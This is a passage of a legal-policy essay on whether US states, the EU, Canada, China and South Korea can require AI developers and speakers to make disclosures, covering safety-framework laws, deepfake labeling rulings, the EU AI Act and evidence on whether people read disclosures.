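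The laws exempt statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, which would protect most sincere predictions. This exemption, which the California State Assembly analysis lists among the amendments, is valuable because the ban might otherwise have deterred companies from discussing risk at all. A hostile attorney general could still challenge some predictions as unreasonable, and a court could address that by applying the ban only to statements of fact.

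A state can also challenge a company's safety claims without making it disclose anything. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of lacking proper safeguards and obstructing investigations. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Office of the Attorney General, 2026) alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by developing and testing models without adequate safeguards. Attorney General Bonta filed the suit in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026). OpenAI might argue that its statements were true or were opinions, but it could not argue that a deception claim compels it to speak. Published frameworks could make such cases easier to bring, since a regulator must identify a clear promise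 to show that a company broke it.

### Can the states do this, or only Congress?

Even if a law doesn't violate free-speech protections, it could still be invalid because a state passed it. The federal government has pressed this objection since December 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that New York's governor signed the RAISE Act shortly afterwards.

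The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify burdensome state AI laws, including any that might violate the First Amendment by compelling developers to disclose information. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court. It also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules. The commission regulates communications networks, and it isn't obvious that Congress has given it any power over AI models.

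Federal law overrides state law when Congress says so, or when an agency acts within powers that Congress gave it. A president's order meets neither condition, so it does not cancel a state law by itself. A place on the Commerce Department's list would not cancel a law either, or prove that it violates the First Amendment. The practical effect is on litigation, because a company that sues a state may now have the federal government on its side.

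Colorado's SB 24-205 requires developers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or housing, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. It also requires notices and assessments of bias. The tracker *AI State Legislation* (2026) reports that xAI sued over the law on April 9, 2026, and that the Justice Department joined the case. An order then suspended state investigations and enforcement while the lawsuit continued, according to the tracker.

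xAI's case against Colorado is mainly about how a model behaves. According to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026), xAI says Colorado would force it to change Grok's training, instructions and answers. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reports its broader claim that developing a model is an "expressive act". SB 53 does not tell a developer what its model should say, so xAI could win in Colorado without affecting SB 53. A ruling that all model development is protected expression would be more dangerous for SB 53. A developer could then argue that the duty to follow its own framework restricts its expression, although the developer would have written those limits itself.

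A challenger could also argue that the law interferes with interstate commerce. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states, and courts have inferred that a state may not discriminate against outsiders or burden that trade far more than the local benefits justify. California is in practice setting a national rule, because a framework published there is visible everywhere and a developer is unlikely to run a separate safety program for Californians.

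Under *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), a state law is not invalid merely because most of its effects are in other states. The Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, even though nearly all the farms it affected were outside California. The ruling makes it harder to challenge state AI laws for their effects elsewhere. These laws also don't favor local companies, and many of the developers that California regulates are based there.

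New York took the extra precaution of covering only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) suggests this may help against legal challenges. The similarity of the three laws also helps, because a developer can satisfy all the incident deadlines by meeting the shortest one, and each state lets its agency accept equivalent federal incident reporting in place of its own. The objection would be stronger if twenty states each required a separate audit or if two imposed duties that no company could meet at once.

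Congress could settle the question by passing a law, but it has struggled to do so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI regulation. In June 2026 two House members, one from each party, offered a narrower proposal. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, their draft would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models." It would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks.

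A bill like this could displace much of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, depending on how courts read "development". SB 53 already provides that it gives way to federal law. But the First Amendment binds Congress as well as the states, so a federal duty to disclose catastrophic risks would face the same objections about opinion and burden. If the Justice Department persuaded a court that the state versions are unconstitutional, it would struggle to defend the federal one.

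## Can people be required to say that they used AI?

A state can probably require a business to disclose that its chatbot, or the person in its advertisement, is artificial. It has much less power to require disclosure from people who use AI to talk about politics, even if the required words are much the same, because the First Amendment protects political parody far more strongly than a sales pitch. Federal judges in California, Hawaii and Montana have all ruled against laws that made speakers label AI-made election material.

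### Chatbots and advertisements

California's SB 1001, in force since 2019, forbids using a bot online to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot complies. The sales provision is about as safe from a First Amendment challenge as a disclosure rule can be, because a state may ban deceptive sales talk outright. The voting provision is more open to challenge, because persuading voters is political speech and the Supreme Court gives even deliberate lies some protection.

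SB 243, the state's companion-chatbot law, requires a notice for adults only where a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must give the notice in every case and repeat it at least every three hours, with a reminder to take a break. In *Another year, another session of AI overregulation* (2026), FIRE, a free-speech organization, objects to blanket chatbot notices because they cover "many ordinary, low-risk interactions where no warning is needed". The reasonable-person condition answers much of that objection for adults. A state would have more trouble defending a required notice on an airline's automated menu, which nobody mistakes for a person.

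Since June 2026, New York has required advertisers to disclose any "synthetic performer" that they know is in an advertisement. The term means a computer-generated figure that looks like a real human performer but not like any identifiable person. Fines are $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones. The law is easier to defend because advertising is the clearest kind of commercial speech. But Zauderer review applies most clearly to facts about what the seller offers, and disclosing that the driver in a car advertisement is synthetic tells viewers nothing about the car. The case for disclosure is stronger when a synthetic performer smiles in a toothpaste advertisement, because viewers may take the smile as evidence that the toothpaste works. New York also exempts advertisements for films, television shows and video games if the synthetic performer appears in the work in a similar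 way, so the law does not apply to most artistic uses.

### Marks that software adds

California's SB 942 puts the duty to disclose on AI companies instead of their users. A 2025 amendment moved its start date from January 1 to August 2, 2026. The law covers providers whose systems make images, video or audio and have more than a million monthly users. They must embed in the output a hidden mark that identifies the provider, the system and the time of creation, and offer a free tool that detects it. They must also give users the option of adding a visible label.

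This arrangement avoids much of the usual free-speech problem. The company states a fact about a file its product made, and viewers see the mark only if they look for it. A user still decides what her picture shows and whether to say that she used AI. The detection tool is not allowed to reveal personal information about her, so the mark should not expose an anonymous author to the public.

FIRE disagrees, arguing in *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems* that compelled speech is suspect even when it is "just metadata". It also testified against a similar bill in Washington State. It objects on legal grounds that such bills cover nearly all AI-made media without targeting any particular harm. It also thinks that labels could backfire by making honest users look deceptive and by leading people to put more trust in unlabeled fakes, which bad actors would make with foreign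 tools or other software.

The worry about honest users applies mainly to visible labels. Evasion is a problem for hidden marks too, but an imperfect mark can still help a newspaper editor decide whether to print a photograph. The objection to the law's purpose is the most serious in court. "Transparency" alone may not count as a substantial interest, so a state that wants to help people verify pictures should say so and collect evidence.

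### Political deepfakes in California

In July 2024, Christopher Kohls posted a parody campaign advertisement in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Elon Musk shared it, and his post drew more than 100 million views. Governor Gavin Newsom replied that manipulating a voice in this way should be illegal, and on September 17 he signed AB 2839. Kohls sued the same day, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff’s Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024).

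AB 2839 prohibited people from knowingly and maliciously distributing realistic fakes of candidates that were likely to harm their reputation or electoral prospects. It applied for 120 days before an election, and anyone who received a fake could sue. Candidates could post labeled fakes of themselves, and satirists could publish labeled satire. A label didn't protect most other speakers, so the law was closer to a ban than a disclosure rule.

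Judge John Mendez suspended the law in October 2024 and ruled it unconstitutional in August 2025. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), he accepted that California had a compelling interest in honest elections. The state had pointed to robocalls in which a fake Joe Biden urged New Hampshire voters to stay home. But he applied strict scrutiny and found that California had narrower options, such as banning only lies about when and where to vote. The law also favored one viewpoint, because it punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not flattering ones. It was also vague, and California's lawyer would not say at the hearing whether it covered the Harris video.

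### Why size and satire matter

The label on satire had to be at least as large as the largest other text on the screen. Political advertisements often use huge captions, and parodies copy them, so in many videos the label would have filled the screen. Judge Mendez found that the requirement "effectively rules out" making the videos. He relied partly on the Ninth Circuit's decision against San Francisco's oversized soda warnings.

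Satire raises a different problem, which a smaller label would not solve. Mendez said that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke". A parody imitates something real and lets the audience work out that it is fake, so telling them first changes the work itself.

California had a reasonable answer, which is that some people don't recognize satire. The judge found that ordinary people had mistaken the plaintiffs' videos for real ones. But he treated this as proof that the law covered satire, rather than as a reason to require labels. When California offered to drop the rule on letter size, he replied that the remaining requirement would single out satire while leaving more harmful fakes unlabeled.

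That reply is a little unfair to California, which had banned many of those other fakes instead of requiring labels on them. It also suggests that a general labeling rule might do better. Mendez had written in 2024 that labeling requirements "if narrowly tailored enough, could pass constitutional muster". His final order protects only Kohls and two other plaintiffs, including the satirical website The Babylon Bee.

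### Hawaii and Montana

Hawaii let anyone distribute a deceptive video of a candidate if it carried a label throughout, in letters as large as the largest text in the video. A speaker who altered an existing recording also had to cite the original. The Babylon Bee sued, and Judge Shanlyn Park struck the law down in January 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) reprints much of her reasoning. She analyzed the law as a restriction on speech and found that teaching voters to spot fakes would be less restrictive. The state's expert agreed that this would help but said it would cost more than a ban. The judge answered that a state may not "sacrifice speech for efficiency".

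Montana wrote a more careful law. Montana Code Annotated's *Use of deepfakes in election communications and electioneering communications* (2025) requires disclosures in 12-point bold type on printed material, or in text at least 4% of the picture's height on video. It exempts satire and parody and applies only within 60 days of the start of voting. Judge Susan Watters still found in September 2026 that it probably violated the First Amendment. According to AI Challenge Watch, she held that it discriminated by content and viewpoint and was not narrowly tailored. The viewpoint problem probably comes from the definition of a deepfake. According to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026), the law covers AI content meant to damage a candidate's or party's reputation or otherwise deceive voters.

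The exemption for satire gave the plaintiffs little practical protection. A candidate had complained about their flyers in April. According to HLLI, the legal group representing the plaintiffs, the state's election regulator accepted that the flyers were satire and said the complaints should end only on the eve of the August hearing. The primary was over by then. The judge ruled that the promised dismissals did not end the case. The Montana case supports FIRE's earlier warning that candidates could use such laws to burden their critics with complaints.

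Montana's required wording was also risky. A sponsor had to state that its flyer "depicts speech or conduct that falsely appears to be authentic or truthful". A committee that added a pride flag to a candidate's photograph to make a point about the candidate's politics would have to call its own message false. "This image was edited with AI" would be easier to defend.

All three rulings come from trial judges within the Ninth Circuit, so courts elsewhere need not follow them. The law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026) counts more than 30 states with laws on AI in political advertising, which most commonly require labels. Minnesota goes further and bans deepfakes meant to influence elections. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the Eighth Circuit left that ban in force in February 2026, but partly because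 a legislator who challenged it had waited 16 months to ask for an injunction.

### Anonymous leaflets and campaign advertisements

Two Supreme Court precedents support different conclusions about requiring labels on political speech. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), Margaret McIntyre had handed out leaflets against a school tax, some signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". Ohio fined her $100 for leaving off her name. The Court ruled for her, reasoning that an author may choose what to leave out of a political leaflet, including who wrote it. Ohio had separate laws against election lies.

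In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court allowed unlimited corporate spending on election speech, but eight justices also upheld a disclosure rule. Under the rule, television advertisements for a film attacking Hillary Clinton had to name the group responsible in text shown for at least four seconds. The Court applied exacting scrutiny, which is easier to satisfy than strict scrutiny, and said such disclosures help voters "give proper weight to different speakers and messages".

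An AI-use label has something in common with both rules. It reveals less than Ohio demanded, because the author can stay anonymous. But it concerns how someone made a message, while the rule in *Citizens United* concerned who was behind it. Judge Mendez refused California's request to use the more lenient test. He thought satire was too different from campaign finance, and added that even a campaign finance law compelling transparency would get strict scrutiny. His first reason is persuasive, but the second is hard to reconcile with *Citizens United*, which remains good law.

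A state would therefore do best to require its label only on paid advertisements by campaigns and political committees. These groups already identify themselves on their advertisements, so another short line would add little burden. A person who posts a meme from her phone is much more like McIntyre.

The state should also put the duty to disclose on the advertiser. After Russian interference in the 2016 election, Maryland required online platforms, including newspaper websites, to publish who had bought political advertisements and for how much. In *Washington Post v. McManus* (2019), the Fourth Circuit blocked the law for the newspapers that sued, finding that it failed even exacting scrutiny. The law burdened publishers that merely carried the advertisements, and Google had stopped taking political advertisements in the state. California's AB 2655 similarly required large platforms to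 block or label political deepfakes. Judge Mendez ruled against it because it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what users post. That ruling is on appeal, according to Holtzman Vogel's *Don't California My Arizona*.

The case for political labels is stronger than the states' record in court suggests. People can treat a written accusation as someone's opinion, but they tend to take a recording as evidence. A label leaves a fake recording available and reaches viewers at the same time. Fact-checks come later, and California's expert testified that deepfakes spread too quickly for the government to counter them. The plaintiffs' expert answered that crowdsourced notes on social media already work on a large scale.

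The classic remedy of answering lies with more speech depends on having time to answer. Mendez quoted Justice Louis Brandeis, who recommended it "if there be time to expose through discussion the falsehood". A convincing fake that appears the night before an election may leave no time. A law limited to the last few days of a campaign would fit this argument better than California's 120-day rule, though someone making a malicious fake would probably ignore the labeling requirement.

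### Should journalists have to disclose AI?

In June 2026, New York's legislature passed the FAIR News Act and sent it to Governor Kathy Hochul. It would require a conspicuous disclosure on news content "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created" with generative AI. The attorney general could seek fines and court orders against newspapers, websites and broadcasters that omitted the disclosure.

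The bill's sponsors want to protect public trust in reporting. Readers have reason to care, since language models sometimes invent facts, and under the Society of Professional Journalists' ethics code, journalists should be transparent. But a professional norm is easier to justify than a legal duty. In *Constitutional Complications with Compelling Journalists to Disclose GenAI Use*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, Calvert (2026) expects courts to apply strict scrutiny. He relies on *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticized, because decisions about what goes into a newspaper belong to its editors.

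Calvert also doubts that labels would restore trust. Democrats and Republicans differ so widely in their trust of journalists that the gap probably has little to do with AI. In a Pew survey, 61% of Democrats and people who lean Democratic said they were confident that journalists act in the public's interest, but only 25% of Republicans and people who lean Republican did.

Enforcement may be the bigger threat to press freedom. To decide whether a story needed a label, the attorney general would have to find out how the newsroom wrote it. Reporters' notes and drafts could become evidence, and an official whom the newspaper had criticized would decide when to investigate. The bill makes this worse because it doesn't define "substantially," so it's unclear how much AI help would require a label.

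The bill exempts content that qualifies for copyright registration. US copyright requires a human author, so many stories that a reporter wrote with some AI assistance would need no label. The bill would mainly cover articles that AI wrote almost alone, which makes it narrower than it first appears and more defensible. But a newspaper might still have to open its records to prove that a person wrote a story. New York could avoid much of this problem by punishing only false claims of human authorship, such as an invented reporter's byline on an AI-written article.

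### When a label becomes a warning

A label such as "made with AI" states a fact that the speaker usually already knows. A warning states a conclusion about what a product does to people, usually to get them to use it less. The government often writes that conclusion, and the company may disagree with it.

From January 2027, California's AB 56 requires social-media platforms to warn young users that the U.S. Surgeon General has linked social media to significant mental-health harms and that social media "has not been proven safe for young users". The warning must appear when a user first opens the platform each day. After three hours of use, it must cover at least three-quarters of the screen for 30 seconds, with no way to skip it, and it must reappear every hour after that.

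NetChoice, the internet companies' trade association, challenged California's social media warning law in October 2026. The suit accuses the state of using concern about mental health to get around the First Amendment, according to Bilyk (2026) in *No 1st Amend exception for CA*. NetChoice says the state may not force services to "act as a mouthpiece", according to Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*. It has argued similarly against Minnesota's warning law, calling the effect of social media on mental health "the subject of intense scholarly and social debate", as quoted in MediaPost's *NetChoice Presses Court To Block Minnesota Warning Label Law* (2026). On November 13, it also sued New York over messages that Foster (2026) calls "state-scripted" in *NetChoice Sues New York*.

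California can reply that its warning is literally true, since a Surgeon General issued such a warning in 2023, and that the required text mentions that social media may have benefits. The Ninth Circuit accepted similar reasoning about Berkeley's phone-radiation notice but rejected it for California's weedkiller warning, which would still have left customers with a disputed message. AB 56 looks more like the weedkiller warning. The size and duration of AB 56's warning also count against it, since the Berkeley notice did not stop anyone from using a phone.

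Other courts have been skeptical of similar messages. A federal judge blocked a comparable Colorado law, according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit approved graphic cigarette warnings but refused to let Texas require warnings about the health effects of pornography, because the science was too disputed. Governments had decades of evidence on smoking, and cigarette warnings, unlike warnings on websites, don't appear where people read and speak.

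California's companion-chatbot law requires operators to disclose a fact, that the chatbot is artificial, and a judgment, that companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors". The second disclosure is mild and takes up little space, so a court might well uphold it. It would be harder to defend if the state required operators to say that chatbots damage children's mental health, or made the warning cover the screen.

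## How far can governments outside the United States go?

California's social-media warning would probably fare better in Canada or the European Union, whose highest courts have upheld warnings that fill half or more of a cigarette pack. Courts there ask whether the duty to make a statement is proportionate, meaning roughly that it does enough good to justify the burden on the speaker, rather than starting with whether the statement is commercial or controversial. Governments there can therefore require more than American ones can, but they have lost cases when they lacked evidence or demanded information that the public didn't need.

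### Proportionality

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, and companies that object to a labeling rule often invoke both. A law may limit either freedom if it leaves the essence of the right intact and is proportionate. A law is proportionate if it can achieve a legitimate aim, burdens the company no more than necessary, and does not impose a burden that outweighs its benefit. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act in July, uses this test to defend new bans on AI systems that make sexual deepfakes.

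Canada's Supreme Court uses a similar test, set out in *R. v. Oakes* (1986). Once a company shows that a law limits its expression, the government must prove that the limit is justified.

The Central Hudson test largely overlaps with the Canadian test, but American judges use it only for commercial speech. Canadian judges apply the same test to a political leaflet and a cigarette pack, but give the leaflet more weight. Canadian courts therefore avoid much of the argument over whether a report on hate speech contains facts or opinions. This approach also makes results harder to predict, because two judges can agree on all the facts and weigh them differently.

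### Wine, water and cigarettes

*Deutsches Weintor* (2012) concerned a German winegrowers' cooperative that advertised its wine as easily digestible because of its mild acidity. EU law bans health claims for drinks with more than 1.2% alcohol. The EU Court of Justice upheld the ban even for true claims, because the cooperative mentioned digestion but left out the dangers of drinking.

In *Neptune Distribution* (2015), a French company wanted to tell customers that its mineral water contained little table salt, which was accurate because most of the sodium came from bicarbonate. The Court confirmed that freedom of expression covers labels and advertising, but it let the EU ban the claim because customers might think the water was low in sodium. Neither company was challenging a duty to disclose information, but both decisions are relevant to such duties because they treat customers' need for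 complete information as a strong reason to control what a seller says.

*Philip Morris Brands* (2016) involved compelled speech, because an EU directive required picture warnings on 65% of the front and back of cigarette packs. The EU's Court of Justice found this proportionate, relying partly on international guidelines that recommend large warnings. The Court gives EU lawmakers wide discretion on complex questions and overturns their choice only if it is "manifestly inappropriate". This standard is much more deferential than any an American court would apply outside *Zauderer* review.

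Canada's government has had to do more to justify its rules. In *RJR-MacDonald* (1995), the Supreme Court voted five to four to strike down a ban on most tobacco advertising and a requirement that packs carry health warnings not attributed to the government. The Court accepted that the state could require warnings, but found that the government had not shown that unattributed warnings worked better than attributed ones. The government had also refused to hand over a study of alternatives to a complete advertising ban.

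Parliament then passed a new law that let companies attribute the warnings to the health ministry, and later regulations enlarged the warnings from a third of the main panels to half. In *JTI-Macdonald* (2007), the Court unanimously upheld the larger warnings. They still limited the companies' expression, but there was evidence that bigger warnings worked, and the companies had lost only some space for their designs.

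If a Canadian government wanted chatbots to carry a warning about catastrophic risk, attributing the warning to the government would help, because nobody would mistake it for the developer's own opinion. Attribution helps less in the United States, where courts blocked California's weedkiller warning even though it was attributed to the state.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act covers American companies that do business in Europe. The chatbot and marking rules apply to providers wherever they are based, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The rules for general-purpose models apply to any company that puts such a model on the EU market. The July amendments postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027 or later, but left the disclosure duties mostly unchanged.

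| Duty | Who gets the information | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot notices and labels on deepfakes and some text (Article 50) | Users and audiences | August 2, 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks (Article 50) | Anyone with detection software | August 2, 2026; December 2, 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Model documentation and training summary (Article 53) | AI Office, business customers and the public | August 2, 2025; August 2, 2027 for models already on the market |
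| Risk assessment and incident reports (Article 55) | Mainly the AI Office | August 2, 2025; August 2, 2027 for models already on the market |

Article 50 has exceptions that address some of the objections American judges have raised. A chatbot needs no notice if a reasonably observant person would find it obvious that they are dealing with a machine. A deepfake in an evidently satirical or artistic work needs a label, but only one that "does not hamper the display or enjoyment of the work". California's rule that the label match the largest text on the screen would fail that standard. Viewers must still get the information no later than their first exposure to the work, so the exception would not fully satisfy Judge Mendez, who thought a disclaimer would spoil the joke.

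AI-written text on matters of public interest also needs a label, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. Most newspapers can meet that condition through ordinary editing. This rule is easier to enforce than New York's FAIR News Act, because an official can ask who approved an article without working out how much of it a machine wrote.

The training summary required by Article 53 is the EU's counterpart to California's AB 2013, and its official template removes some of the vagueness that xAI complains about. Developers must name the large public datasets they used and list the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content taken, or for small companies the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. They can give the amount of data in broad ranges. The template requires more detail than the general categories that xAI and OpenAI have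 posted in California, and an illustrator or publisher could check the list for a particular website. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation but still have to publish the summary.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Much of this information goes to the AI Office, not the public. An American company that objects to publishing its own risk assessment may therefore find the European duty easier to accept, even though it has to tell the regulator more.

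### Codes of practice

The Act leaves many details to voluntary codes. The general-purpose AI code came out on July 10, 2025. According to Houthoff's *AI Act*, the code's chapters on transparency and copyright help companies comply with Article 53, while its chapter on safety and security covers only models with systemic risk. The safety chapter gives developers two to 15 days to send a first report of a serious incident, depending on the harm.

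Google, OpenAI and Mistral agreed to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act, according to Particle.news' *Google Signs EU AI Code of Practice While Meta Declines*. xAI signed only the safety chapter, even though safety reports are harder for an American state to defend than the training summaries xAI is challenging in California.

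A second code, on marking and labeling AI-made content, followed in June 2026 and had 266 signatories by November 18. Meta signed this one, but Reinisch (2026), in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, warned against a growing array of labels that "end up overwhelming people". The European Commission's list of signatories also includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not xAI.

Companies that sign the labeling code can rely on it to show that they comply with the law. Others must prove that their own methods are adequate, and the European Commission says different market authorities will assess them individually. Companies can therefore decline to sign, but they face some pressure not to. Having this choice helps the EU defend the code, since a company that dislikes a particular measure can propose another.

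### Protecting trade secrets

A European court may well uphold a duty to describe training data but reject a duty to describe it exactly. In *ABNA* (2005), the Court of Justice considered two EU rules for makers of animal feed, adopted after contaminated feed caused a series of food scares. The Court upheld the rule that made them print the percentage of each ingredient on the label, with a 15% margin of error. It struck down the other, which made them give the exact composition to any customer who asked. The Court found this disproportionate because rivals could copy the recipes and customers did not need that much precision to be safe.

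The AI Act's training summary looks more like the first rule. Its preamble calls for a summary that is broad in scope but not technically detailed, so that developers can protect trade secrets. A list of domains is still sensitive, and a developer could argue that it is closer to a recipe than the Commission admits. But the list doesn't reveal how the developer filtered the data or how much weight it gave each source in training, which a rival would also need.

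More detailed information goes to authorities that must protect it. The Act's *Article 78*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, requires them to safeguard trade secrets and source code. An implementing regulation in force since August 10, 2026, adds procedures for protecting confidential information when the Commission evaluates a model or considers a fine.

Privacy can limit publication too. In 2022, the Court of Justice struck down an EU rule that opened registers of companies' owners to the public (*WM and Sovim*). The court found that public access intruded on the owners' private lives more than the fight against money laundering required. New York and Illinois avoid much of this problem by collecting AI developers' ownership statements without publishing them.

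### Legal challenges

No company appears to have challenged the AI Act's disclosure duties in an EU court, but this is weak evidence that the duties are lawful, because a company can rarely challenge an EU statute directly. It usually has to wait until an authority applies the statute to it, and then argue that the statute is invalid. The Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models only in August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A developer with $10 billion in revenue could therefore be fined up to $300 million, while SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. The first dispute may well concern safety, since lab incidents prompted the Commission's early inquiries (Euronews, 2026, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*).

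Amazon's lawsuit over the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, better shows how a challenge might go. The law makes the largest platforms publish a searchable archive of their advertisements. Amazon objected that this would reveal confidential business information, and in 2023 a judge suspended the requirement while the case went on. The vice-president of the Court of Justice reversed that order in March 2024. He accepted that Amazon would probably suffer serious and irreparable harm, but found that the public interest in enforcing the law without years of delay outweighed it. In American courts, a company that has shown a likely free-speech violation can usually get the requirement suspended during its case. In November 2025, the EU's General Court ruled against Amazon on the merits, finding the limits on its rights justified. Amazon said it would appeal.

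The other case to watch is X's challenge to a €120 million fine. The Commission imposed the fine in December 2025 under the same law, partly for a "lack of transparency of its advertising repository" and for not giving researchers access to public data, as Gript reports. X, its parent company xAI Holdings and Elon Musk each appealed on February 16, 2026, according to Agence Europe's *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA*. A ruling on these duties would show how closely EU judges examine a transparency fine against a company that resists disclosure, though it would not decide whether the AI Act is valid.

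### China and South Korea

China's labeling rules, in effect since September 1, 2025, require AI services to put a visible or audible label on content that could confuse people, and a hidden label in the file's metadata that identifies the provider. Platforms must check uploads for the hidden label. If it's missing, they mark a post as possibly AI-made when the user says it is, or as suspected when their own software finds signs of AI. A user can ask the AI service for a file without the visible label, but the service must then keep a record for at least six months. The rules therefore cover more of the distribution chain than California's or the EU's, and they threaten anonymous speech more. Chinese courts can't strike down a law for violating free speech, so nobody can test in court whether the rules are proportionate.

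South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, is closer to the European model. Businesses must tell users in advance that a service uses generative AI and label what it produces, with a softer rule for artistic works. Developers of the largest models must also assess risks and report the results to the government. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Korea's Constitutional Court applies a proportionality test, and in 2012 it struck down a law that made people verify their identity before posting on large websites. An AI label that leaves the author anonymous would be easier to defend than that law.

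### Publishing in Europe but not at home

The First Amendment restrains only American governments, so it gives a US company no defense against an EU fine. The company can comply or keep its model out of Europe, as Meta did with some of its Llama models. But Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the EU AI Act may cover even models that a company never releases to the public.

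Complying in Europe weakens part of xAI's case at home. Anyone in California can read a summary posted for Europeans, and published information is no longer a trade secret. If xAI satisfies the EU by listing the domains it scraped, it can hardly claim that California is taking that list from it. It would also struggle to argue that publishing the same list again is unduly burdensome.

The free-speech claim holds up better because a company that complies with a foreign regulator does not lose its right to refuse an American one. The company could also argue that California needs no law of its own if consumers can already read the European summary. California could answer that AB 2013 requires facts the EU template may not cover and applies to systems released only in the United States. It could add that a judge in Los Angeles cannot stop the EU from weakening its rules.

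European law does less to help Americans who want to read about AI companies' safety practices. Under the general-purpose AI code, developers send their full safety frameworks and risk reports to the AI Office, and publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. If US courts struck down the publication duties in SB 53 and similar laws, companies would still have to report to the AI Office, but researchers and customers might see much less.

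## Do people read mandated disclosures and act on them?

Almost nobody reads a long disclosure on a separate page. A short one shown as people make a choice can change what some of them do, usually slightly. Most of the evidence comes from disclosures about food, loans and software, but it is relevant to xAI's claim that customers have no use for training-data summaries.

### Terms that almost nobody opens

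Software license agreements set out what buyers may do with a program and what they can claim if it fails. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two of every 1,000 shoppers opened the license, and most of those read no more than a small part of it.

This matters because many economists and lawyers had argued that a few careful readers could protect everyone else. If enough customers refuse bad terms and the seller can't tell who they are, it has to offer everyone better terms. Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde, who developed this "informed minority" argument in 1979, gave an example in which a third of buyers had to be informed for this to work. In the 2009 version of their paper, Bakos and colleagues estimated that a software seller would be better off losing every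 customer who read the license than adding maintenance and support to its terms. They caution that sellers may still offer decent terms to protect their reputations.

Even if only a small share of users read a disclosure, they can add up to a fair number of people. If one in 1,000 users of a chatbot opened its training-data summary, a service with 100 million users would have 100,000 readers, probably including some journalists and researchers. But the developer would have little reason to worry about sales. Business customers might put more pressure on the developer, because one hospital can buy access for thousands of staff. The developer could settle some complaints by offering the hospital a special contract, which would not help other users. Training a separate model for the hospital would be much harder, so complaints about training data might lead to changes that benefit all users.

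People often skip or skim disclosures shown on a screen. MeasuringU's *Do Users Read License Agreements?* reports that half of about 2,500 people who saw a license page while installing a program spent six seconds or less on it, and estimates that at most 8% read the whole license. Slippery Rock Gazette's *It's Worse than We Suspected* describes an experiment by researchers at York University and the University of Connecticut in which 74% of participants skipped the privacy policy. The others spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that should have taken half an hour to read. By accepting the terms, participants agreed to share all their personal data with the National Security Agency.

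Skipping these documents is often sensible because they take so long to read. According to Out-Law, a legal news service, researchers timed 93 people as they skimmed a 934-word privacy policy, about a third of the average length. Most took three to six minutes. The researchers estimated that if Americans read the policy of every site they visited, once a year for each site, the time they spent would be worth $652 billion.

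Cookie notices and the short privacy labels in app stores require less reading, but the six-second figure suggests that many people will click past any notice that keeps them from what they came for. And a parent whose child's school requires a particular app can't use its privacy label to choose another one.

### What calorie counts do

A calorie count on a menu is among the easiest disclosures to use because it is one number next to the food. American judges also treat it as a model factual disclosure, so its effects are a useful guide to what the disclosure laws easiest to defend in court can achieve.

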